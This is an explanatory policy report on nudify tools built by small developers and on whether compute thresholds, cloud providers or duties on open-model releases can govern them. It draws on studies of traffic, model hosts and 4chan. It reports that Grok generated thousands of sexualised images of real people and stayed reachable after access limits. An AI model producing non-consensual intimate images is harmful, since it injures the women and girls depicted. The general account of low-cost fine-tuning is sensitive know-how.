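# Governing harmful AI built by lone developers and small teams

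## How one person can build a harmful AI tool

Training a general AI model from scratch takes a company, a skilled team and a great deal of computing power, but adapting an existing model takes much less. Several companies publish their trained models for anyone to download, and a person with moderate technical skill can alter one, offer it through a website and charge people to use it. Most people who do this make something harmless or useful, but some make tools whose main purpose is to hurt others. A *small developer* is a person or small team that builds or adapts an AI tool outside any company, university or laboratory with its own review process, so nobody else has to approve the tool before the public can use it.

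The best-documented example is the *nudify tool*, a site, app or chat bot that makes a fake nude or sexual image from a photograph of a real person. These pictures belong to a wider class of abuse, *non-consensual intimate images*, which are real or fake intimate images made or shared without the consent of the person in them. Most of the targets are women and girls. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the AI version to December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of fake nudes of female celebrities with a face-swapping program.

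Small developers also build tools for fraud, hacking and other harms, and since 2023 sellers have offered chatbots that write phishing messages or malicious code. Nudify tools have the longest enforcement record, partly because they appeared earlier. Reddit banned its main deepfake community in February 2018. Ding and colleagues record that 47 US state attorneys general have since written to search engines and payment firms, and that Congress has passed a law on the removal of images. A European Union ban on nudify systems took effect on 2 December 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). Visibility probably matters as much. Nudify services look for ordinary customers on the open web, where researchers can count them. Every image also shows a particular person who may complain or sue, whereas the target of a phishing message rarely learns what software wrote it.

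### From a general model to a specialised one

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called *parameters* or *weights*. During training, a program feeds the model examples, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The trained weights encode the model's abilities. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can refuse requests, log them, or close accounts. With an *open-weight model*, such as the image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. The company that released the model cannot switch off downloaded copies, and users can remove the filters that came with it.

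*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, to change what it does. It costs a small developer little because the existing model can already draw faces, skin, fabric and light. Often it can draw nude bodies too, because developers trained many of these models on pictures scraped in bulk from the web. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harms, names three widely used picture collections in which researchers found pornography, non-consensual intimate images and, in some cases, images of child sexual abuse.

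Full fine-tuning still adjusts every weight, which calls for expensive hardware and produces a second file as large as the original. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, avoids both costs. A model stores its weights in grids of numbers. Take one grid, W, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Full fine-tuning may change all one million numbers in it. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin grids: B, with 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplied together, B and A give a grid of the same shape as W, so the adapted model uses W + BA wherever the original used W. The two thin grids contain 16,000 numbers between them, or 1.6 per cent of the million. (The 8 is the "rank", and whoever trains the add-on picks it.)

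The product is a small add-on file that works only with the larger model. According to ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a handful of photographs is enough to make an image model reproduce a specific person's face or body. People trade these add-ons by the thousand on *model hosts*, websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai where users upload and download models. One person can therefore train an add-on, a second upload it and a third use it without any of them knowing each other.

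*Packaging* makes a model usable by people who cannot install software. The developer puts the model behind a website, app or chat bot, so that the user only has to upload a picture and press a button. One model can have several packages. In January 2026 the social network X limited image generation by its chatbot Grok to paying subscribers, after the chatbot had produced thousands of sexualised images. Ding and colleagues recount that journalists soon found free users could still reach the same model through Grok's own website and mobile app.

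Packaging also turned sexual deepfakes from a hobby for enthusiasts into a consumer product. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) examined the tutorial threads of the leading forum for them at the time. Creators there struggled to collect enough pictures of the target's face, learn the software, and get powerful hardware, for which some turned to free cloud computing. Indicator (2025), a publication on digital deception, dates the change to 2023, when girls in many countries began to discover that classmates had made nudes of them. By then, making one took only a single photograph and an internet connection.

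Nobody has yet measured how many nudify services run on open-weight models. ISD describes Stable Diffusion and Flux as the typical foundation, but Ding and colleagues note that the services seldom disclose which model they use, and they know of no study that has traced the link between models and nudify apps. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz examined the largest sites and found at least two that send customers' photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is direct evidence, but it covers very few sites, and the label does not prove what runs on the server. Packagers also don't strictly need open weights, since people have obtained sexualised images of real women from the closed models of xAI, Google and OpenAI. Rules for those who release open models would therefore reach only some nudify services.

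### From a finished tool to a paying customer

A small developer who has a working model and wants to earn money from it depends on *intermediaries*, firms that provide services the developer needs but do not make the tool. ISD surveyed the technical records of 181 nudify sites in March 2026, and we can use its results to follow the developer from one firm to the next.

The developer needs a web address. Namecheap sold the addresses for 65 of the 181 sites, and GoDaddy and Cloudflare each sold about 12 per cent. He also needs a digital certificate, because browsers warn visitors away from sites without one. Google Trust Services issued 58 per cent of the certificates and the non-profit Let's Encrypt 31 per cent, both through automated systems that require very little proof of identity. Finally, he needs a company to deliver his pages and absorb attacks on them. Cloudflare did this for 104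 sites and the hosting firm Vercel for another 28, so two companies served nearly three-quarters of the sample. In an earlier survey, published by Indicator in July 2025, the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos reviewed 85 nudify sites by hand and found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of them. Customers could sign in with a Google account on 53 of the 85.

The developer then needs visitors. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a little over half of the visits to the ten largest sites in ISD's sample were direct, which usually means that the person typed the address or had saved it. A quarter came from unpaid search results, 16 per cent from links on other websites, 3.6 per cent from social media and 2.7 per cent from display advertising. Few people know a new site's address, so these averages probably understate how much a newcomer needs advertising. Indicator found that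 nudify advertisements on Meta's platforms typically promoted smaller sites and apps, with tens of thousands of visits or downloads a month. A developer can also reach users through app stores and the messaging service Telegram, where ISD counted at least 36 bots that make such images inside the chat window.

Customers face very few obstacles. Mantzarlis and Shultz tested ten sites with a lifelike picture of a woman who does not exist, to avoid exposing a real one. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began processing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Many sites ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph has consented, but the reporters saw no sign that anyone checks. Once the free attempts run out, the customer pays, sometimes as little as a dollar an image, so the developer needs a payment firm or a way around one.

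ISD stresses that there is no indication the infrastructure companies know their role. One person can build a business from their services because they are cheap, automated and open to almost anyone.

### A map of the whole supply chain

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian of Brown University mapped all these parts together. They drew on more than a hundred sources, including academic studies, journalism, terms of service, lawsuits and statutes, and included a technology only if several concrete sources documented its role in the abuse. Their map has 11 kinds of technology in five roles.

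| Role | Technologies | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative AI models; generative AI interfaces | The pictures used in training, the model, and the site, app or bot that packages it |
| Distribution | Distribution channels | Places where finished images circulate, from social networks to dedicated sites |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | Technical help for makers and a supply of new users |
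| Infrastructure | Developer platforms; critical service providers | Storage for code and models; hosting, domain names and sign-in |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | Card and cryptocurrency payments |

The map is mainly useful for showing which parts existing rules cover. When Ding and colleagues compared it with 63 state laws in the United States, they found that only five explicitly addressed a technology or its provider. Nearly all the others addressed the individual who makes, requests or shares an image. The map does not yet show regulators how much each part depends on the others, and its makers name those connections as the next thing to study. A payment firm and a search engine each fill one box, but a service might survive losing one far more easily than losing the other.

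### Selling a service and generating at home

Nobody needs all 11 technologies. The number a person needs depends mainly on whether they sell to others or make images on their own computer.

A commercial service needs customers and suppliers, so intermediaries such as search engines and web hosts can interfere with it. If search engines stop listing the service, fewer people find it. If its host drops it, the site goes offline until the operator finds another host.

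*Local generation* means running a model on one's own machine, without a service provider. According to ISD, which observed the practice mainly on the anonymous message board 4chan and on technical forums, people usually consult a guide, download a model and the software to run it, generate images at home, and post them through anonymous websites. Once the files are on the machine, there is no payment for a card company to refuse and no website for a host to take down. ISD concludes that measures against platforms and payments largely miss this route. Outsiders can still act where people get the files, usually a model host, and on the channels that carry the images to others.

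Generating images locally takes more patience, skill and hardware than uploading a photograph to a website, which presumably limits how many people do it. But a person with no technical skill can get a locally generated image by asking for it. On one 4chan board, 43 per cent of the posts that ISD collected were requests for somebody else to nudify a picture. Regulars fulfil such requests, some hoping for payment and others for the board's admiration.

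The two routes attract people on different platforms. ISD found more than 5,700 links to commercial nudify sites in its sample of posts on X, whereas links on 4chan and Telegram led mostly to guides and free software. Much of the policy debate is about what users do when a commercial service closes. They may give up, move to a rival, or learn to use the free software instead, and the case for closing the service depends heavily on which they do.

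### DeepNude, 2019

DeepNude, an early app for Windows and Linux, turned photographs of clothed women into nudes. It did not work on men because its training pictures showed only women. As the BBC reported in *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*, its makers offered a free version that covered the result with large watermarks and a $50 version that put only a small "fake" stamp in one corner. In June 2019, an article on the technology site Motherboard brought so many visitors to the app's website that it crashed.

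On 27 June, according to Poynter (2019), the developers announced that they were withdrawing the app. They promised refunds, said that the probability of misuse was too high, and asked owners not to share their copies. Those copies kept working because the program ran on the buyer's own computer and needed nothing from its makers. In the withdrawal notice, quoted in Thalen's *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos*, the developers wrote, "Surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web". Users uploaded copies to GitHub, a large host for software code, which banned them, but others continued to spread elsewhere.

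Most of what the public knows about the aftermath comes from a report that the deepfake research company Deeptrace published that autumn. Fortune (2019) relayed its finding that people were independently repackaging and reviving the software. According to the security company Sophos, which relayed more of the report, someone had cracked the program, copies were circulating through code repositories and file-sharing sites, and two new websites were selling what they advertised as improved versions, at prices from $1 a photograph to $20 for a month of unlimited use. The original developers had meanwhile changed their minds about making money from the app. On 19 July, 22 days after withdrawing it, they listed it for $30,000 on an online marketplace for businesses, and an anonymous buyer bought it. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* also mentions the July sale.

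The episode is good evidence that a small developer cannot recall a program that already runs on other people's machines, even with a sincere effort. It is weaker evidence that withdrawing a tool achieves nothing. Ding and colleagues put the app's active users at more than 95,000, but no published count shows how many people used the copies. The sale also makes the case harder to interpret, because the new owner may have got the program from its makers rather than from a leak.

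### How many sites and visitors

Two recent counts, taken together, appear to show rapid growth in the commercial market. Lakatos examined 85 sites in mid-2025. The website Thred, summarising that work, reports that they had 18.5 million visitors "in the last 6 months". That figure is almost certainly a monthly average, because Indicator later put the traffic of just ten leading sites at nearly 10 million visits a month in the same period. Less than a year later, ISD found 181 sites with 40.1 million unique visitors a month.

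The total number of visitors more than doubled, but so did the number of sites listed, and both surveys average about 0.22 million visitors per site. The longer list therefore accounts for the whole increase, and the lists differ partly because Lakatos and ISD selected sites differently. Lakatos reviewed sites that sell nudification. ISD ran repeated searches on three search engines, followed links from the results and from social media posts, and kept any site that could make sexualised images from an uploaded photograph, including face-swap tools, clothes-changing tools and general picture editors without adequate safeguards. There may well have been more nudify sites in 2026 than in 2025, but these two surveys are not enough to establish that.

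Older counts show the problem more clearly. ISD cites a study by the research firm Graphika that found 24 million visitors to only 34 providers in a single month of 2023. Compared with the 18.5 million in 2025, that would suggest the market is shrinking. An earlier ISD study, which 404 Media covered, found 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites. Short lists tend to contain the biggest services, so their average traffic per site is higher.

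| Count | Period | Sites | Monthly total | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | September 2023 | 34 | 24 million visitors | 0.71 million |
| Lakatos | First half of 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million visitors | 0.22 million |
| ISD, earlier study | 2025 | 31 | 21 million visits | 0.68 million |
| ISD | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million visitors | 0.22 million |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | over 10 million visits | 1.0 million |
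| Mantzarlis | October 2026 | 10 | over 38 million visits | 3.8 million |

The last two rows are the best evidence of growth, because the same publication counted visits to ten leading sites in the same month of successive years. However, the 2025 figure covers ten of the top sites that Indicator was tracking, while the 2026 figure covers the ten most visited, so some of the increase may come from the change in the list. ISD's ten largest sites, under its broader definition, averaged about 54 million visits a month in the winter between the two counts, which shows how much the figures depend on which sites are counted. All the ISD figures are estimates that the analytics company SimilarWeb models from partial data, and ISD treats them as a guide to scale only.

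The number of people behind ISD's 181 sites is smaller than 181, perhaps much smaller, because some operators run more than one. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) linked four of the best-known services to one loosely affiliated network. When ISD examined 28 of its 181 sites, it found at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to share an operator. Operators keep several sites partly to reach different audiences and partly, it seems, to have a spare when one goes down. The number of people who use these tools is harder to estimate, because website traffic figures leave out Telegram bots, phone apps and everyone who generates images at home.

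## The case for regulating laboratories and computing power

The people who run nudify services are numerous and hard to identify, so many proposals for governing AI start instead with the few, well-known companies that train large general models and with the chips those companies need. Supporters argue that a regulator can watch a handful of firms closely at modest cost, and that rules for those firms also shape what everyone else can build.

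Only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, which produces a model among the most capable of its day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says such runs happen once or twice a year. The expense keeps others out. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.) Those figures exclude staff and any computing beyond the main run.

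The chips also come from very few suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power and cooling. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common training chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can spot.

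Detection is less certain for smaller clusters. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, their $7 million buys about 3.9 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would provide those hours in 16 days, and a cluster of 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, would take a little over five months. A determined organisation could therefore train a very large model in secret, but most companies want customers for their models and have little reason to try.

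Regulating large AI developers also affects small ones, because nearly every tool that a small developer now builds derives from a model that a much larger organisation trained. If that organisation removes nude pictures from its training data or keeps the weights private, it changes the starting point for thousands of later developers, whereas closing a nudify site affects only one service.

Regulators also need a way to decide which models deserve attention before release. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, but a developer can estimate in advance how much computing a training run will need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and subjects whoever exceeds it to closer scrutiny. A *compute threshold* applies that rule to the number of FLOP used in training.

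### The thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than models above the threshold are presumed to be, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

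The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) urges it to designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

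A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Models above it normally do if they generate language, or make images or video from text. Their developers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and most must also write technical documentation. Free and open-source releases are exempt from much of the documentation requirement.

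Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing that went into the original. Even then, the paperwork covers only the changes and the new training data. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

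Under another part of the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a "high-risk" system (one with a sensitive use, such as hiring) becomes its provider, regardless of how much computing power they use. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that a 2026 amendment delayed the duties on accuracy and instructions for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). It applies to models trained using more than 10²⁶ FLOP (*California SB 53*, 2025, AGORA copy). Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

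Under SB 53, a small developer who downloads another company's very large model and fine-tunes it for a few minutes is not a "frontier developer". The law counts fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ total, but the definition covers only someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to cross that threshold.

New York's law uses the same two tests, 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, requires the largest developers to help fund a new supervisory office, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

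The federal government now relies on a test of ability instead of a FLOP count. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models its framework covers. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order says it does not require developers to obtain a licence.

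Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models are covered among the unknowns. Every model publicly linked to the framework so far comes from a leading laboratory.

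### Fifteen minutes on a consumer graphics card

A small developer's work can fall far below the scale these rules target. Suppose a small LoRA job runs for 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, on a consumer graphics card that does about 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The job uses 10¹⁴ × 900 = 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 10¹⁷. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a hundred million times higher.

| Line | FLOP | Multiple of the 15-minute job | Time on the same card |
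|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute fine-tuning job | 10¹⁷ | 1 | 15 minutes |
| EU fallback for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² | 330,000 | 11 years |
| EU guide to what counts as general-purpose | 10²³ | 1 million | 32 years |
| EU fallback for modifying a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33 million | 1,100 years |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 100 million | 3,200 years |
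| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 1 billion | 32,000 years |

The one-third rule is relative, so a smaller original model lowers the threshold. But a 15-minute job could exceed one-third of the original computing only if the original training would have taken less than 45 minutes on the same card. No useful image generator can be trained that quickly. Larger fine-tuning jobs also rarely come close to one-third. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent of the computing in the main training run. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest share they knew of was 14 per cent.

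Thresholds low enough to cover the nudify developer would also cover many other people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has counted at least 201 models above the EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that may exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. In the eight proposals for international treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the lowest threshold for monitoring a training run was 10²² FLOP, which is below the EU's but still 100,000 times the computation used in the 15-minute job.

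A threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP would cover the job, along with an enormous amount of ordinary work. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, can perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, it would reach the threshold in a little over five minutes. A regulator would have to deal with students, hospitals and hobbyists, most of whom had done nothing that concerned it. The threshold also wouldn't separate harmful jobs from the rest, because an add-on for undressing people can take exactly as much computing as one for imitating watercolours. The two differ in the pictures that the developer trains them on.

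### What a cloud firm can see

Many developers rent computing power instead of buying it, so the companies that supply it could check who their customers are, notice suspicious work, or refuse it. This approach doesn't depend on a threshold, since a company can turn away a customer of any size.

How much a cloud company can see depends on what it sells. If it rents out bare machines, it knows who pays, which chips the customer uses and for how long. Heim and Koessler consider it an advantage that such a company can verify the amount of computing without looking at the customer's data or model. But that privacy makes a small harmful job hard to detect, because the company could tell a nudify add-on from a watercolour add-on only by inspecting the customer's files. Businesses pay cloud companies partly to keep those files confidential.

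Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gave cloud firms a reporting role (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The order assumed that these firms could identify and report relevant training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Its rule for computing clusters applied to those capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the combined speed of a million of the consumer cards in the example above.

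Identity checks could reach much smaller customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The legal basis for the identity checks was an executive order from January 2021, while the basis for the reporting duty was Biden's order. Commerce had not finalised the rule when the Trump administration revoked Biden's order on its first day in office (Mondaq, 2026). The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty but left the 2021 order in place.

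Even a finished rule would have had modest effects on nudify developers. It covered only foreigners, so a developer in Ohio could have rented the same machine without an identity check. A verified name also does not reveal what the customer is doing. The rule would mainly have helped police or a victim's lawyer identify the person behind a cloud account after they had traced a service to it. That would still have been useful, given how little proof of identity the other suppliers in this market require. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include identity checks by computing providers.

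Such checks are harder in smaller rental markets. Some offer a single card by the hour, whose private owner may have no compliance staff. Even at $1.80 an hour, a 15-minute job brings in 45 cents, too little to pay for much investigation of the customer. If the large cloud firms became strict, these markets would be an obvious alternative for nudify developers. It is not known how many already use them.

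Running a finished model for customers, a process called *inference*, takes more computing over time than a short fine-tuning job. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing threshold rules and finds that they all attach duties to training rather than inference. Adding an inference threshold would probably not expose nudify businesses either. If one image takes ten seconds on a consumer graphics card, a service that makes 100,000 images a day would need about 12 cards running constantly, which is a very small order for a cloud firm.

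A person who uses their own graphics card avoids the rental market. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. The hardware controls they describe, such as licences that a chip must hold before it will run, are for specialised AI chips, and they point out that older and general-purpose chips lack the built-in security for such controls. Physical detection fails even for systems much larger than a home computer. A hundred H100 chips fit in a 12-metre container whose cooling units look like those of many commercial buildings, and a gaming computer uses less power than an electric kettle.

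### OctoML and Civitai, December 2023

A company that runs the model itself sees far more than one that rents out machines, because it receives each written request and returns each picture. In 2023 the model host Civitai let people generate images on its website, and a company called OctoML did the computing on Amazon's servers. On 5 December, 404 Media published an investigation that drew on leaked messages in which OctoML executives acknowledged that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". The messages also showed that OctoML knew about sexual images of real people made without their consent, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. The fullest account is 404 Media's follow-up, *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

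OctoML at first planned to keep Civitai as a customer. It added a filter so broad that the request "woman nude" produced an error message, and Civitai encouraged its users to complain to OctoML about blocked pictures. OctoML then ended the relationship, citing its commitment to "the safe and responsible use of AI" in a statement that PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023) also included. By Saturday 9 December, four days after the investigation appeared, Civitai was telling users that it had a possible replacement and that sexual images might return the next day.

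The episode shows that a computing provider can act within days, without a new law, when it can see what its customer produces. But knowledge alone had not been enough, since OctoML's executives had discussed the images before the press did and the company acted only after publication. The announcement of a possible replacement suggests that another supplier was willing to take the work, though it does not show that the service came back unchanged.

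Civitai did tighten its own rules on the day of the investigation. It began to block requests that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, and it automatically applied an add-on meant to keep children out of sexual images. By that evening the add-on had run on more than 1.4 million images. When 404 Media tested the celebrity filter two days later, it still got sexual images of some celebrities. These changes came before OctoML left, so publicity explains them better than the loss of a supplier does. None of the changes affected people who downloaded models from Civitai and ran them at home.

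### Whether thresholds were meant for this

Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly answer the arithmetic by pointing out that nobody designed the thresholds to catch a nudify developer. Heim and Koessler describe them as an "initial filter" for models that might cause large-scale harm. Training compute predicts a model's abilities imperfectly, and abilities predict risk imperfectly, so they want regulators to follow the filter with proper tests. They also write that most AI rules should not depend on training compute, and that criminal law "of course" should not. The EU's ban on nudify systems follows the same logic by targeting what a system does.

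California's law has a similarly narrow purpose. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A nudify service may harm thousands of women one at a time without meeting that definition. The legislature also said it aimed to protect smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. SB 53 can therefore miss a small developer and still do what its drafters intended.

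The reply shows that this test of thresholds is unfair, but thresholds still do not reach small developers directly. The remaining argument is that small developers' tools descend from larger models that thresholds could cover, and current thresholds support it only weakly. Training an image generator generally takes far less computing power than training the largest language models, so the typical ancestors of nudify tools probably fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, and well below 10²⁶. The EU's lower threshold may cover some of them, but the duties it triggers concern documentation and copyright.

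The EU's systemic-risk rules cover serious effects on fundamental rights as well as disasters, so they could matter more if future image generators become much larger. They could also apply to a very large closed model that makes sexual images on demand, as Grok did. A large company would be responsible in both cases. For the open-weight models that small developers already use, the question is whether companies should have to build in safeguards before releasing the weights. A legislature can impose that duty on a model regardless of the computing power used to train it.

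### Falling costs

Critics also say that thresholds become obsolete. Heim and Koessler report that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $7 million training run would cost $700,000 after seven years. Better algorithms lower the cost further by reaching the same ability with fewer operations. Techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, while adding very little to the compute counted toward the threshold.

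*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that developers might avoid a threshold by splitting a training run into parts and reporting each separately, or by *distillation*, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. No existing regime has an independent technical way to detect either method, or even to confirm the figures that developers report.

Heim and Koessler accept that the link between computing and risk will weaken, but expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. The Commission must update the EU threshold when technology requires it, and from 2027 a California agency must review the state's definitions every year. But a regulator who lowers a threshold to keep up with cheaper training brings more and smaller organisations under the rules, and their computing clusters are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that detection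 becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100s, even if nobody is hiding anything.

This criticism is sound, but it does not explain why thresholds miss nudify tools. DeepNude already ran on ordinary computers in 2019, four years before Biden's order introduced its threshold, so falling costs are not the reason such tools fall below it. Falling costs matter more for abilities such as advanced hacking, which appear first in the largest models and may later appear in cheaper ones that anyone can download. California's legislature anticipated this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

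A direct test of ability, like the one in the June 2026 order, works better as costs fall because it could identify a dangerous model that was cheap to train. However, the framework depends on developers volunteering their models to the government, and a person who adapts a downloaded model to break into computers will not do so. To deal with such people, the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases under existing hacking and fraud laws against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers.

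## The case for duties on those who release open models

A duty on release, unlike a compute threshold, would depend on what the finished model can do and what its developer did to limit misuse before publishing it. Supporters argue that whoever publishes a *base model*, a general model that other people adapt, determines much of what small developers can build. The publisher chooses the training pictures, what to test, and whether to release the weights. The last chance to change any of this is just before release, because nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have copied them.

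Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue at length for these duties in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, and their main precedent is the release of two image generators in 2022. In April, OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 on its own servers. It had removed sexual pictures from the training data and blocked requests for explicit images and for celebrities. Researchers later got some sexual images out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make such images of particular people. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights, after training it on web pictures that included pornography. The release came with a licence and a content filter that users could switch off. Variants of the model became standard tools for making fake nudes.

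The comparison does not show whether filtering the data or withholding the weights mattered more, because OpenAI did both. Withholding the weights does not guarantee safety, as Grok, a closed model, produced 7,751 sexualised images in its peak hour.

### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured what people had done with the open image models. They collected the records of every model that uploaders had labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai. They found 34,439, of which four in five were LoRA add-ons and almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. Users downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 times each.

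Many of the people depicted are not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the models carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. The researchers also hand-sorted a second sample from Civitai and Hugging Face and found more than 2,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux that depicted real people. Of these, 96 per cent depicted women.

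These figures count all models of real people, whether or not they were meant for making nudes. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude". But Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, and the researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. The tags therefore don't show how many of the models people used for abuse. An add-on that only reproduces a face can also produce a nude if the underlying base model can draw one, so the potential for abuse depends partly on what the base model's publisher released.

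Hawkins and colleagues used tutorials and uploaders' notes to estimate the minimum needed to make an add-on: about 20 photographs, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory (as much as a high-end gaming card has) and 15 minutes. The 15-minute figure comes from a single video tutorial, and some of the most popular models used around 200 photographs, so a good result may well take longer.

The study's best evidence for the publisher's influence is the timing of the uploads. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and the number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped that month. By December, 44 per cent of the Flux add-ons in the study's Civitai sample depicted real people.

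### Which models people use on 4chan

Download counts show little about the images people make. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, looked at the images themselves. From 27 January to 8 March 2026, they collected 80,366 posts and 49,874 media files from threads on a 4chan board where people ask others for sexual images. They used software to discard pictures that were not sexual, then used one detector to find images generated entirely by AI and another to find real photographs in which AI had replaced the clothing. That left 15,902 images. They also checked 200 of the 8,203 videos by hand, found that over 98 per cent of that sample was AI-generated sexual content, and counted all 8,203, for a total of 24,105 items.

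People who were not celebrities made up 55.8 per cent of the targets. Two AI agents classified the targets and were right on 88 of 100 test images, so the true share could lie below half. The estimate is still far above the 4.7 per cent that Cui and colleagues cite from earlier research, which looked at places that deal mainly in celebrities.

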